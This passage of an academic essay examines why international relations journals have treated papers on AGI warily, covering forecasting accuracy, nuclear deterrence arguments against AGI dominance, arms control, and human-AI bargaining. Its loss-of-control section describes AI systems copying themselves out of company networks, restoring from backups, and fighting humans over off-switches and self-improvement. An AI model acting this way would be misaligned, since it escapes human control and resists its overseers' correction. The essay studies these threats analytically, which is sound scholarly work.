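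Few IR scholars took up the proposal. *International studies in an unpredictable world* (Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, 2021) used the TRIP database and its own coding to classify the predictions in IR articles. A growing number of articles offered predictions, but nearly all were generalisations, such as that one type of state is more likely to go to war than another. Only a small and stable share made predictions about a concrete situation, and fewer still told a detailed story or gave a time frame. *Forecasting Practices in Academic IR* (Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, 2019) had found 160 forecasting articles in leading IR journals between 2006 and 2015.

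This is the best documentary evidence of how a paper about AGI would look to a journal's readers. A paper predicting that one state will have AGI by 2035 and use it to dominate the rest names a situation, tells a story and gives a date. Such a paper would be unusual in these journals whatever its subject. Authors may be as responsible as referees for the rarity of such forecasts, as they may be for the lack of papers on AGI.

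### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock supplied the numbers for a more general distrust of experts. From the mid-1980s he asked people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living to forecast events around the world. A typical question had three possible answers: things would stay as they were, there would be more of something, or there would be less of it. The experts gave a probability for each. Katzenstein puts the totals at 280 participants and 28,000 predictions. (He describes the participants as volunteers from all walks of life, but the results mattered because they were professionals.)

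One way to score forecasters is to add up the squared gaps between their probabilities and what happened, so that a lower score is better. On a question with three possible answers, someone who knows nothing and gives each a one-third chance always scores 0.67. An expert who puts 80% on one answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.06 when right and 1.46 when wrong, and so must be right more than 57% of the time to average better than 0.67. Experts who are often right can therefore still score badly if they are overconfident.

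Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. On average, the experts did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than simply extending existing trends. Tetlock called people who explained everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily foxes. The foxes were clearly more accurate, though even they did not do much better than organised guesswork. Both a writer who derives the whole future from self-improving AI and a theorist who derives it from the balance of power look like hedgehogs.

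*Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions* (Donovan 2019) found that IR scholars' record of prediction in TRIP's polls was mixed but better than critics had allowed. In 2015, for instance, 72% correctly thought a violent confrontation in the South China Sea was unlikely. This was a real success, but it is easy to be right about unlikely events by predicting that they won't happen. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who always predicts that it won't happen will be right in about 19 years out of 20, but wrong in the year when a correct forecast would matter most.

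### What forecasters have learned to do

Forecasting has since recovered some of its reputation. Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency ran a tournament in which thousands of people forecast world events, mostly no more than a year ahead. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Katzenstein reports that the team's best performers, the "superforecasters", were almost twice as accurate when working in small teams as untrained experts working alone.

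Researchers on war also made progress. The *Journal of Peace Research* published a special issue on forecasting in 2017 and, in 2019, a description of ViEWS, a conflict forecasting system based at Uppsala University. Every month, the ViEWS team forecasts deadly political violence for up to 36 months ahead. It began with Africa, forecasting for whole countries and for squares of land about 55 kilometres across. Africa has more than 10,000 of these squares, so the team can check its forecasts against over 120,000 monthly outcomes a year. Outcomes in neighbouring squares and successive months are not independent, but the team still gets far more feedback than any Cold War theorist had.

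These forecasts work partly because violence tends to continue where it has already begun. Outbreaks in peaceful places are much harder to predict. The first AGI would be hard to predict for a similar reason, and forecasters would have no earlier cases to learn from.

Forecasting is also limited by how far ahead it looks. Katzenstein finds encouraging results for about three to five years ahead and considers longer-range forecasting impossible. Jarrod Hayes, an IR scholar who took part in the Good Judgment Project, noted that even the best forecasters were accurate only in the near term, and thought that IR might largely have to give up prediction.

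Long-range forecasting seems to be possible on some slow-moving subjects. Poast points out in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* that some very distant events are easy to predict, such as the continents eventually joining up again. He was commenting on a 2023 study in which Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. It is hard to say whether AGI can be forecast this far ahead, because it depends on both computing power, which has grown fairly steadily, and research breakthroughs, which have come irregularly.

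A single distant event also gives almost no opportunity to find out who forecasts well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to work out why. The concerned group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. If no such catastrophe happens, the result will favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25, because they gave that outcome a 99.88% chance and the concerned group gave it 80%. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by a factor of about 167, but it might leave nobody alive to compare the forecasts.

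### Dates, probabilities and conditional claims

A paper on AGI may give a date ("AGI will arrive by 2035"), a probability ("there is a 10% chance that it will arrive by 2035") or a conditional claim ("if one state gets AGI a year before the others, it will be able to dominate them"). Referees who distrust forecasting have good reasons to reject some of these claims but rather poor ones for rejecting others.

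Distrust of dates is well founded, because they imply more precision than forecasters have achieved even on familiar subjects. Katzenstein cites a study of the officials who set American interest rates, who have excellent data and forecast only a short way ahead. Fewer than 4% of their forecasts from 1992 to 1998 were exactly right. That standard is harsh because it counts near misses as failures, but a forecast that names a precise year for AGI is open to the same test. An author can usually leave the date out.

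A probability is more modest, but it can look more solid than it is. Forecasters can base a 10% chance of rain on thousands of similar days, but a 10% chance of AGI by 2035 rests on judgment. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes using two numbers rather than one. "Belief" is the share of the evidence that supports a claim, and "plausibility" is the share that does not count against it. If 10% of the weight of evidence supports AGI by 2035, 30% counts against it and 60% points neither way, then belief is 10% and plausibility is 70%. Both numbers still come from judgment, but the gap between them shows a referee how much is unknown, which a single figure of, say, 30% would hide.

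IR scholars normally make conditional claims. Singer called them contingent predictions and thought them by far the most useful kind for governments, because they link a particular choice to its consequences. His example was the diplomat George Kennan's 1947 argument that if the West dealt with the Soviet Union firmly but without provocation, the Soviet Union would be contained and eventually behave like a more ordinary great power. Kennan did not need to know in what year this policy would work to give policymakers something to act on.

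A forecast of when AGI will arrive can be judged separately from a claim about its effect on international politics. Suppose an author puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at 10% and the chance that, if so, its first owner would dominate other states at 30%. The chance of both is 3%. A referee who thinks the 10% is a guess should give little weight to the 3%, but has not yet addressed the 30%, which depends on how governments, armies and nuclear deterrents work. IR scholars are better placed to judge that than AI researchers.

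The end of the Cold War also gives some reason to doubt conditional claims. The expectation that failed in the 1980s was that the Soviet Union would become more aggressive if its power declined. Its power did decline, but it did not become more aggressive. A referee could fairly suspect that predictions about the effects of AGI derived from realist theory will do no better. But that is a reason to distrust realist theory on every subject, including those on which the journals publish it every year.

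The condition also has to be likely enough to matter. Nobody would referee a paper on the balance of power after an alien landing, however good its logic. For AGI the bar is probably low, since even a few per cent chance would justify studying something that could end the competition between great powers. But if nobody ever builds AGI, events can never prove the conditional claim wrong. The groups in the adversarial collaboration dealt with a similar problem by looking for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their minds the most. An IR scholar could do the same by working out how small leads in AI should already be benefiting the states that have them.

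### How well people have forecast AI

Forecasters have been tested on AI, the subject that referees would be asked to judge. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various fields to forecast dangers to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions. Four of these were about how well AI would perform on tests, and the table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result.

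| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One unlikely result proves little, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, but four are harder to dismiss. The same advances in language models lay behind all four, so the results were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. Even without independence, that chance can't be higher than the chance of the least likely result, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%. The experts' forecasts were more accurate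 but still underestimated the pace of progress.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. For the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50 per kilogram and the median expert $3.50, but the actual figure was $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they did. Their errors on AI therefore seem to be specific to AI rather than the result of general pessimism about technology.

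The two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions. Both clearly beat members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. That is mildly encouraging for people who extrapolate progress in AI, at least over two or three years. Singer's warning that most social trends eventually level off, and that the trend line doesn't show where, applies to longer periods.

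Enthusiasts have made the opposite mistake, and often a larger one, by predicting advances too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still needed radiologists in 2021. Referees who remember this history have a sensible reason to doubt new predictions that confidently give a date.

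The enthusiasts expected too much of AI and the superforecasters too little, but the two sets of errors aren't quite comparable. The enthusiasts chose their own predictions and had a reason to impress people, while the superforecasters answered set questions and had an incentive to be accurate. Because the superforecasters were more careful and their errors are more recent, those errors probably tell us more about the present. But they were about test scores, whereas Simon was wrong about machines doing all human work, which is much closer to what AGI means. On the 38 questions, people who feared the long-term risks of AI were not noticeably more or less accurate than those who did not.

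The tournament also included a question on whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Naming a judge avoids having to choose among the many definitions of AGI, but it makes the answer depend on Bostrom's opinion.

Given this record, referees should be as suspicious of confident statements that AGI is far away as of confident statements that it is near. Horowitz's 2018 expectation that narrow systems would matter most to armed forces for two decades was a forecast, and so is any scope condition that assumes AI will stay roughly as it is. These forecasts attract less scrutiny because they take up only a sentence or two in an introduction, and because predicting no great change seems cautious, as it did with the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

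### From 1989 to the referee's report

The idea that memories of 1989 led referees to reject papers on AGI is an inference, but a reasonable one, because scholars kept discussing the episode. Two decades later, in *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?*, Cox (2009) described the collapse as the point at which the history of modern IR in many ways begins. Many of the scholars who refereed papers after 2014 would have studied the debate as students or taken part in it.

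Katzenstein comes nearest to connecting the two subjects. His book treats AGI and the limits of political forecasting as parts of one problem, the mixture of calculable risk and deep uncertainty in world politics. He writes that AI could threaten the survival of the species or produce a leap in knowledge, and that "we simply do not know" which. But he is writing about AGI, not about how journals should judge papers on it, and he evidently doesn't think uncertainty makes a subject unfit for scholars.

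There is also evidence against a general ban on forecasts. In the summer of 1990, months after scholars had failed to foresee the end of the Cold War, the field's leading security journal, *International Security*, published John Mearsheimer's "Back to the Future". It argued that Europe would probably become less stable once the Cold War order had gone. *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2003) examines other articles from those years that tried to predict where the new system was heading.

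Mearsheimer had a theory that the referees already knew, which most writers on AGI lacked. His forecast applied realism to Europe, so reviewers could judge each step even if they doubted the conclusion. This suggests that referees who say "we can't predict the future" may sometimes have a different objection, such as that the author's picture of AI is unfamiliar or that the claim sounds like science fiction. An author could test this by removing every date and probability from a rejected paper and submitting only the conditional argument. If the next referee still called it speculative, the objection was probably to something other than forecasting.

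## What IR theory makes of dominance and loss of control

A referee who accepts that a paper on AGI lacks cases and relies on forecasts may still think its argument is wrong. Referees judge claims partly by the theories they hold, and an outsider has to infer those judgments from other writing. The best evidence is a group of essays from 2025 in which IR scholars assumed AGI would exist and asked what would follow. Most are in a collection edited by Mitre and colleagues, and Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute behind it, published others separately. The scholars wrote by invitation and under their own names, so they were probably more patient with the premise than an anonymous referee would be. An argument that failed to persuade them would very likely have had trouble in review.

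### The nuclear revolution objection

James Fearon's chapter is the one that anyone writing about dominance most needs to answer. He uses "AGI" for everything from today's language models to superintelligence, because people have drawn revolutionary conclusions from all of them. He doubts that any of these systems would let one state conquer a nuclear-armed state.

Fearon starts from the theory of the nuclear revolution. A nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so the relative size of armies and economies matters much less than it did before 1945. North Korea has 7% as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares older wars between great powers to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by running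 a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

To undo this, AGI would have to let its owner either destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could launch them or stop almost all of them in flight. Destroying them before launch would mean finding and hitting every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden store at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them against the real target, so Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the odds reliably. Suppose there are 200 targets and each attack has an independent 99% chance of success. The chance that all 200 succeed is about 13% (0.99^200). At 99.9% each, it is about 82%, which leaves nearly one chance in five that at least one weapon survives.

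The defender can also make the problem harder. It can build decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and send codes on paper. It can choose a route by tossing a coin, and no intelligence can predict the result without detailed information about the toss. If the oceans became transparent, submarines could hide in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If missile defence became nearly perfect, a state could smuggle small bombs into its enemy's cities, as criminals smuggle drugs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

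Fearon also objects that when a sceptic names a countermeasure, the other side imagines a new power that defeats it. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He admits that an AGI able to brainwash a country's leaders would defeat deterrence, but adds that nuclear weapons might not be among the five worst problems in that case. The complaint is fair but applies to both sides, since bombs in lakes and smuggled bombs are also imaginary, and a government has to build each countermeasure before it needs it.

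### Cheap interceptors and attacks on command

In the most detailed reply to Fearon, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a disarming strike has always been physically possible but far too expensive. The defender is safe because of the cost-exchange ratio, the amount one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomical. Pimpale expects AI to take over most of the design, engineering and paperwork behind military hardware, and thinks this could cut costs by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s.

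The leader in AI could then afford several enormous projects at once. Radar satellites would look for mobile launchers and the faint wakes of submarines, and underwater drones would follow the submarines. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down the missiles that survived. Warheads accurate to within a few metres could be small enough to cause little fallout and kill tens of thousands of people rather than millions, which might weaken leaders' moral reluctance to use them. No project would have to work perfectly, because the others could make up for its failures. This argument is stronger than the usual one about a single decisive weapon, and Fearon's chapter doesn't fully answer it.

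The numbers are weaker than the logic, however. A tenfold saving would cut the interceptor's price to $1 million, the same as the missile's, but in Pimpale's example of defence winning, the interceptor costs $100,000. Pimpale also cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend roughly 50% to 70% of their money on research, engineering and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from factories and parts. Some of it might, since a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand, but the defender's decoys are already cheap.

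*superintelligence vs the second strike*, a post, adds that an attacker might not need to do everything at once. The attacker first kills or cuts off the people who can order retaliation. This would not prevent retaliation permanently, but it might delay it by minutes or hours, giving the attacker time to hunt for the remaining weapons. The attacker would then use missile defences against any that survived. Suppose the defender has 600 warheads, about as many as China. A strike that destroys 95% of them leaves 30, and a defence that stops 90% of those lets three through.

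Three warheads can still destroy three cities. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a podcast interview, reports the two analysts' view that most leaders would not gamble without complete certainty, and that some states have systems designed to retaliate even if an enemy disables their command networks. The summary agrees that certainty is lacking. Fearon's conclusion therefore depends on how much risk leaders will take. It holds if they all insist on near certainty, but not if one of them would accept the loss of three cities for permanent supremacy. Fearon notes that strategists have argued since the start of the nuclear age about how much to fear such a leader.

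### Dominance without conquest

Another reply accepts that nobody can safely invade a nuclear state but denies that this does much to rule out dominance. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year. If two economies start out equal and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade.

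Fearon answers that America's vastly larger economy has not enabled it to stop North Korea's weapons programme. But North Korea is a poor guide to what a great power wants. The Kim family is fairly safe at home but has almost no say in the rules of trade, the standards for new technology or the use of space. If China or the United States ended up in that position, most people would say that the other had come to dominate the world. Fearon is probably right that a surviving nuclear rival rules out a decisive advantage in Bostrom's strict sense, but a weaker kind of dominance would still be the largest change in world politics for a century.

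Whether such a lead would last is more a question for economists than for strategists. A RAND report on early leads in AGI sets out two views. In the first, rivals invest and imitate until the lead disappears, and only the speed is in doubt. In the second, AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that let the leader entrench its position. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match the best American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay about the report, warns against reading too much into this, because two countries' models can converge while their economies do not.

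### Weapons for individuals

Fearon thinks the worse danger is that AGI could help individuals and small groups make biological, chemical or perhaps radiological weapons, and help them spread so much distrust that governments can no longer get people to act together. If AGI let anyone design and release a deadly pathogen, he writes, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. A lone attacker may have none of the reasons states have to hold back, such as fear of retaliation and of infecting their own populations.

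One can doubt that AGI could help a superpower disarm its rival and still fear what it could do for a terrorist, because a disarming strike fails if one step in hundreds goes wrong, whereas terrorists need only one success in hundreds of attempts. If 1,000 groups each have a 0.5% chance of releasing a dangerous pathogen, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995^1000, or more than 99%.

That 0.5% could be far too high, because knowledge is only one of the obstacles. Fearon acknowledges in his notes that manufacturing and spreading an agent is a separate and difficult task, and that experts disagree about whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen. AGI might also speed up vaccine development. Still, this is the claim about AGI that would be easiest to publish in an IR journal. Scholars have written about terrorists and weapons of mass destruction for decades, and the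 obvious remedy, cooperation between the United States and China to stop the spread, resembles what the superpowers did about nuclear weapons.

### Cleverness and speed in war

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and nuclear states fight over things they would not risk their cities for. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, asks what advantages AGI would bring in such wars. He makes no claim about how soon it will arrive, and considers two ways it could help, by making better decisions and by making them faster.

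Better decisions help less than one might expect, because a competent enemy avoids being predictable. Suppose an attacker can advance by a northern or a southern road and the defender can guard only one. If the defender chooses by tossing a coin, any attacker, however intelligent, will meet the guarded road half the time. Weisiger's example is the German conquest of France in 1940, which depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If the Allies had noticed sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off the German army. Even if an AGI had found the best plan available, the plan would still have been a gamble.

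The military advantage of speed is limited too. In Ukraine, each side has answered the other's drones with jamming equipment and even nets. Firepower is now so great that no system survives for long near the front, so an army that relied on AGI would constantly have to replace its systems, and its factories would limit how fast it could do so. Even complete victory might not bring political control. The United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength.

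The point about factories is the most vulnerable. The coin toss protects the defender only while the attacker has too few forces to use both roads, and an AGI could make the attacker stronger by running its industry rather than its battles. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner imagined robot factories producing billions of drones, which would remove the limit Weisiger relies on. Fearon also thinks the biggest military effect might come through industry, but expects people to slow it down, because even a brilliant weapon design requires thousands of small decisions by organisations with conflicting interests. That describes today's defence ministries very well, but it may not describe a state that had handed many of those decisions to machines.

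The argument for political limits on dominance is stronger, because a state with superior weapons may still not know how to govern a hostile population. But a dominant state might only want to stop its rivals from building their own AGI, which it could do without occupying their territory.

### Leaders who believe in dominance

Even if Fearon and Weisiger are right that AGI will not bring dominance, a leader who expects it to could still start a war. Karl Mueller focuses on this problem in another chapter of the RAND collection. A state that expects to lose the race might attack its rival's data centres, chip factories or researchers before it is too late. Its leaders would need both a motive and a belief that attacking would do them more good than harm. Mueller therefore argues that their beliefs about AGI matter more than how fast it is really coming. He compares their possible state of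 mind with that of Japan's leaders in 1941, whose desperation led them into a disastrous war.

Mueller thinks deterrence would usually work against large attacks because the consequences are obvious. Sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are harder to deter because the attacker may hope to stay hidden. A government can protect its AI projects, threaten to retaliate or reassure its rivals, but these measures interfere with each other. For example, a well-protected data centre can't also serve as a hostage that proves its owner's good intentions. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military advantages AGI could give it.

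*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* also concludes that the overall probability of war is low, but a state seems more likely to attack to keep its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib raised the same worry in an essay for Lawfare, that a country with AGI might attack before its rivals could catch up.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, is the only contributor to the RAND collection who argues at length that AI is heading for disaster. He thinks the usual reasons for optimism are weaker for AI. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy, contacts between armed forces and hard thinking about deterrence, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months. A "flash war" might start by accident if automated systems on both sides reacted to each other before any person understood what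 was happening.

Mueller's advice about overselling also helps only if the military promise of AGI is false. If it is true, playing it down would be a deception that rivals would probably see through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) assumes instead that the leader's AI systems could easily overpower other states, and considers ways to reassure them. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how the systems behave. Developers can't yet make AI systems follow such rules reliably, and letting another government check the systems involves unsolved technical problems.

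### The period before AGI

Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no government can tell how close its rivals are. She applies the security dilemma, in which a state that can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers understood each other poorly and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A fast race could therefore be safer than a slow one, she argues, provided governments can see each other's test results and computing power. AGI might then help keep the peace by showing leaders how a rival would probably interpret their next move.

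Brundage replies that speed is itself the danger. He says that AI companies sometimes used to hold back a finished model for many months, but now typically give outside testers a few days to a few weeks. He allows that better procedures may explain part of the change. But the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all let the company relax its safeguards if competitors do.

Two other contributors doubt the benefit Kreps expects. Fearon argues that AGI could not predict whether a war would break out or turn nuclear, because the outcome depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. Mueller thinks decisions about war would be among the hardest things for AGI to forecast. If they are right, shared forecasts would be least reliable in the crises where leaders most needed them. Kreps also concedes that a state which reveals its progress while its rival hides could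 fall behind. Her argument works for a race that is fast and open, but the fear of losing that makes states race also gives them a reason to keep secrets.

### Arms control

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why treaties are unlikely to solve these problems. They place AI in what they call the "dead zone" for arms control. AI's military and civilian uses look alike, so cheating is easy, and AI is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspection reveals too much. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks, but an inspector of an AI system might see algorithms and data that the country uses everywhere.

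They suggest that the leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for instance by giving it special hardware or digital watermarks. Governments have created such differences before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way, but by the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos and left the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell them apart.

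Brundage is more hopeful about inspection. The most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which are made by a few companies and housed in data centres that are difficult to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and ask what each large group was doing. But he accepts that outside signs alone probably wouldn't show whether the work was civilian or military. So Vaynman and Volpe are probably right that states couldn't verify a ban on military AI, but Brundage may be right that they could verify safety rules for the largest projects. Anyone worried about a runaway lead or loss of control would care more about the safety rules.

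Vaynman and Volpe add in a footnote that their cartel is possible only if the first state to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage that would let it eliminate its adversaries. They have good reasons to expect rough parity between the powers, but their solution assumes that the claim about dominance is false.

### Time to respond

Nearly all the sceptical arguments assume that the lagging state has time to react, whether by building Fearon's decoys, finding an answer to a new weapon, as Ukraine and Russia have done, or copying the leader's system. The papers differ widely on whether it will have that time.

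| Author | When AGI might arrive | What the argument needs |
|---|---|---|
| Kreps | In 15 to 30 years | A quick and fairly open final stretch |
| Mueller | Not before the 2030s | Leaders who can still weigh the costs of an attack |
| Vaynman and Volpe | In five to ten years | No substantial gap between the leading powers |
| Fearon | No date given | Time for defenders to build countermeasures |
| Brundage | By the end of 2027, for work done on a computer | Changes too fast for diplomacy |

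When superintelligence arrives matters less than how long only the leader has it and how much the leader can build in that time. *superintelligence vs the second strike* illustrates this with a hypothetical case from the 1950s. In reality, each new nuclear technology came slowly enough for the other superpower to adapt. But the United States would have been strongly tempted to strike first if it had suddenly acquired a complete force of modern missiles while the Soviet Union still relied on bombers.

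The sceptics have much stronger arguments than their opponents if a lead in AI grows over ten years. But several of their objections assume slow change, and these fail together if the lead grows over a few months and the leader can quickly turn designs into hardware. IR theory doesn't predict how fast AI will improve or how fast robots can build factories, so a referee who rejects the claim about dominance on theoretical grounds is also relying on a forecast.

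### Why loss of control fits IR badly

The same scholars say much less about loss of control. Fearon discusses five security problems listed in an earlier RAND paper, but on the fourth, artificial entities that threaten global security on their own account, he says only that he has no "considered views". In a footnote, Mueller sets aside the possibility of AI starting wars by itself as unlikely and avoidable, at least in the near term. Kreps defines AGI as an engine of prediction and planning, "not an artificial person". Vaynman and Volpe compare AI to the internal combustion engine. Brundage does argue that people could lose control of AI. He writes that it is getting easier to build systems that know what people want but remains harder to make them care, and that a system might copy itself out of a company's network to pursue its goals with less interference.

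This division follows from how IR theories separate actors from instruments. Most of them start with states, which have territory, a population and an interest in survival. They treat technology as something that changes what states can do and what they must spend or risk to do it, but that has no aims of its own. Scholars have added other actors, such as companies, terrorist groups and international organisations, but all of these consist of people. An AI system that acts against its owner's wishes should count as an actor, but the theories have treated it as an instrument.

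The difference between dominance and loss of control affects the conclusions as well as the vocabulary. Nuclear deterrence works on states because they have cities they want to keep. A commenter on *superintelligence vs the second strike* pointed out that an AI could restore itself from backups, so it might accept the destruction of 99% of its own side if its enemy lost everything. The nuclear revolution is therefore a strong objection to the claim that one state could conquer the others, but it shows very little about an AI that has escaped control.

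IR scholars don't have to treat AI as an actor to study loss of control. They can study it as a kind of accident that competition makes more likely, as Brundage does when he observes that neither the United States nor China wants the other to lose control of its systems. This helps explain when states would race and when they would cooperate, but not what an escaped system would do next or whether people could reach an agreement with it.

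### Bargaining with an AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein tries to answer that last question with one of the field's standard tools, the bargaining model of war, which Fearon set out in 1995. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be some peaceful division that both prefer to fighting. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), prominent scholars hold that rational parties fail to reach such a deal only when they lack information or can't make credible promises.

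Goldstein applies the model to AI systems whose goals conflict with people's, that can plan strategically and that are about as powerful as people. They also need some way to act together, which might mean forming a kind of government or rising up inside an existing state, as in a civil war. Alternatively, a single very capable system might act alone.

Suppose people and AIs are dividing resources worth 1. People would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a share *d* of the resources. Fighting is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to people and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AIs. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, it is worth 0.4 to each. People will accept any deal that gives them at least 0.4, and the AIs will accept any deal that gives people at most 0.6, so both sides prefer any division between those two points to war. (Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which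 would leave no range here.) The width of the range always equals *d*, so a more destructive war leaves a wider range of deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If people put their chance of winning at 70% and the AIs put theirs at 60%, people demand at least 0.56 and the AIs at least 0.48, which adds up to 1.04, more than there is to share. Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely because people and AIs may analyse the same evidence in very different ways and have no earlier wars to learn from. People may also assume that AI systems will always be docile and put their own chance of winning at 100%. They would then offer no more than 0.2, and any AI that thought it had more than a 25% chance of winning would rather fight.

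A change in power can also prevent a deal, even when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. War destroys a fifth of the resources, and a war in the first round settles who gets what remains in both. People have a 90% chance of winning now but would have only a 20% chance in the second round. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.36 in the second, because by then the AIs would fight rather than take less than 0.64. The total is 1.36, so people do better by attacking. If their chance fell only to 70%, peace could be worth as much as 1.76 to them, and a deal would be possible.

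In this example people start the war, the reverse of the usual story about AI, though the AIs might foresee the attack and strike first. Goldstein expects large and sudden changes in power because AI systems improve with more computing power, sometimes gain abilities abruptly and may come to improve themselves. Compromise over an off-switch or the AIs' right to improve themselves would be especially difficult, because any concession would strengthen one side in the next round of bargaining.

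His third concern is that a war would be hard to limit. People often limit wars by observing obvious lines that both sides recognise, such as a river, a border or the difference between soldiers and civilians. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 from a limited war and 0.1 from a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. His remedies include giving AI systems property rights so that they gain from trade, and a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica.

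The model's main weakness is that it covers only a middle range of power. Goldstein says that it does not apply to people stepping on ant-hills, and a superintelligence might be to people what people are to ants. Avoiding war is also a low standard. If people's chance of winning fell to 5%, peaceful deals would still be possible, but they would give people only between 0.04 and 0.24. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which an AI with strong bargaining power and no concern for people leaves them below the baseline, even if it depends on them completely. People could lose control of their future through a series of agreements, each better for them than fighting.

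Even so, Goldstein (2025) shows that the state-as-actor assumption is easier to relax than the 2025 essays suggest. The bargaining model needs two sides with conflicting aims, some idea of their odds and something to lose, but those sides need not be states. The paper appeared in *AI and Society*, which is not an IR journal, although the model comes from Fearon, who had no considered views on AI as an independent agent.

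## Journals outside the discipline, 2014 to 2022

Goldstein's choice of *AI and Society* followed a practice of publishing outside the discipline that was about ten years old. By 2012, philosophers writing about how to control a superhuman AI were publishing in their own field's journals, such as *Minds and Machines*. Authors writing about how states or companies would compete for such a system often chose interdisciplinary journals or a new computer-science conference on AI ethics. These outlets also used referees, but they came from other fields and followed different instructions.

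### What the editors asked for

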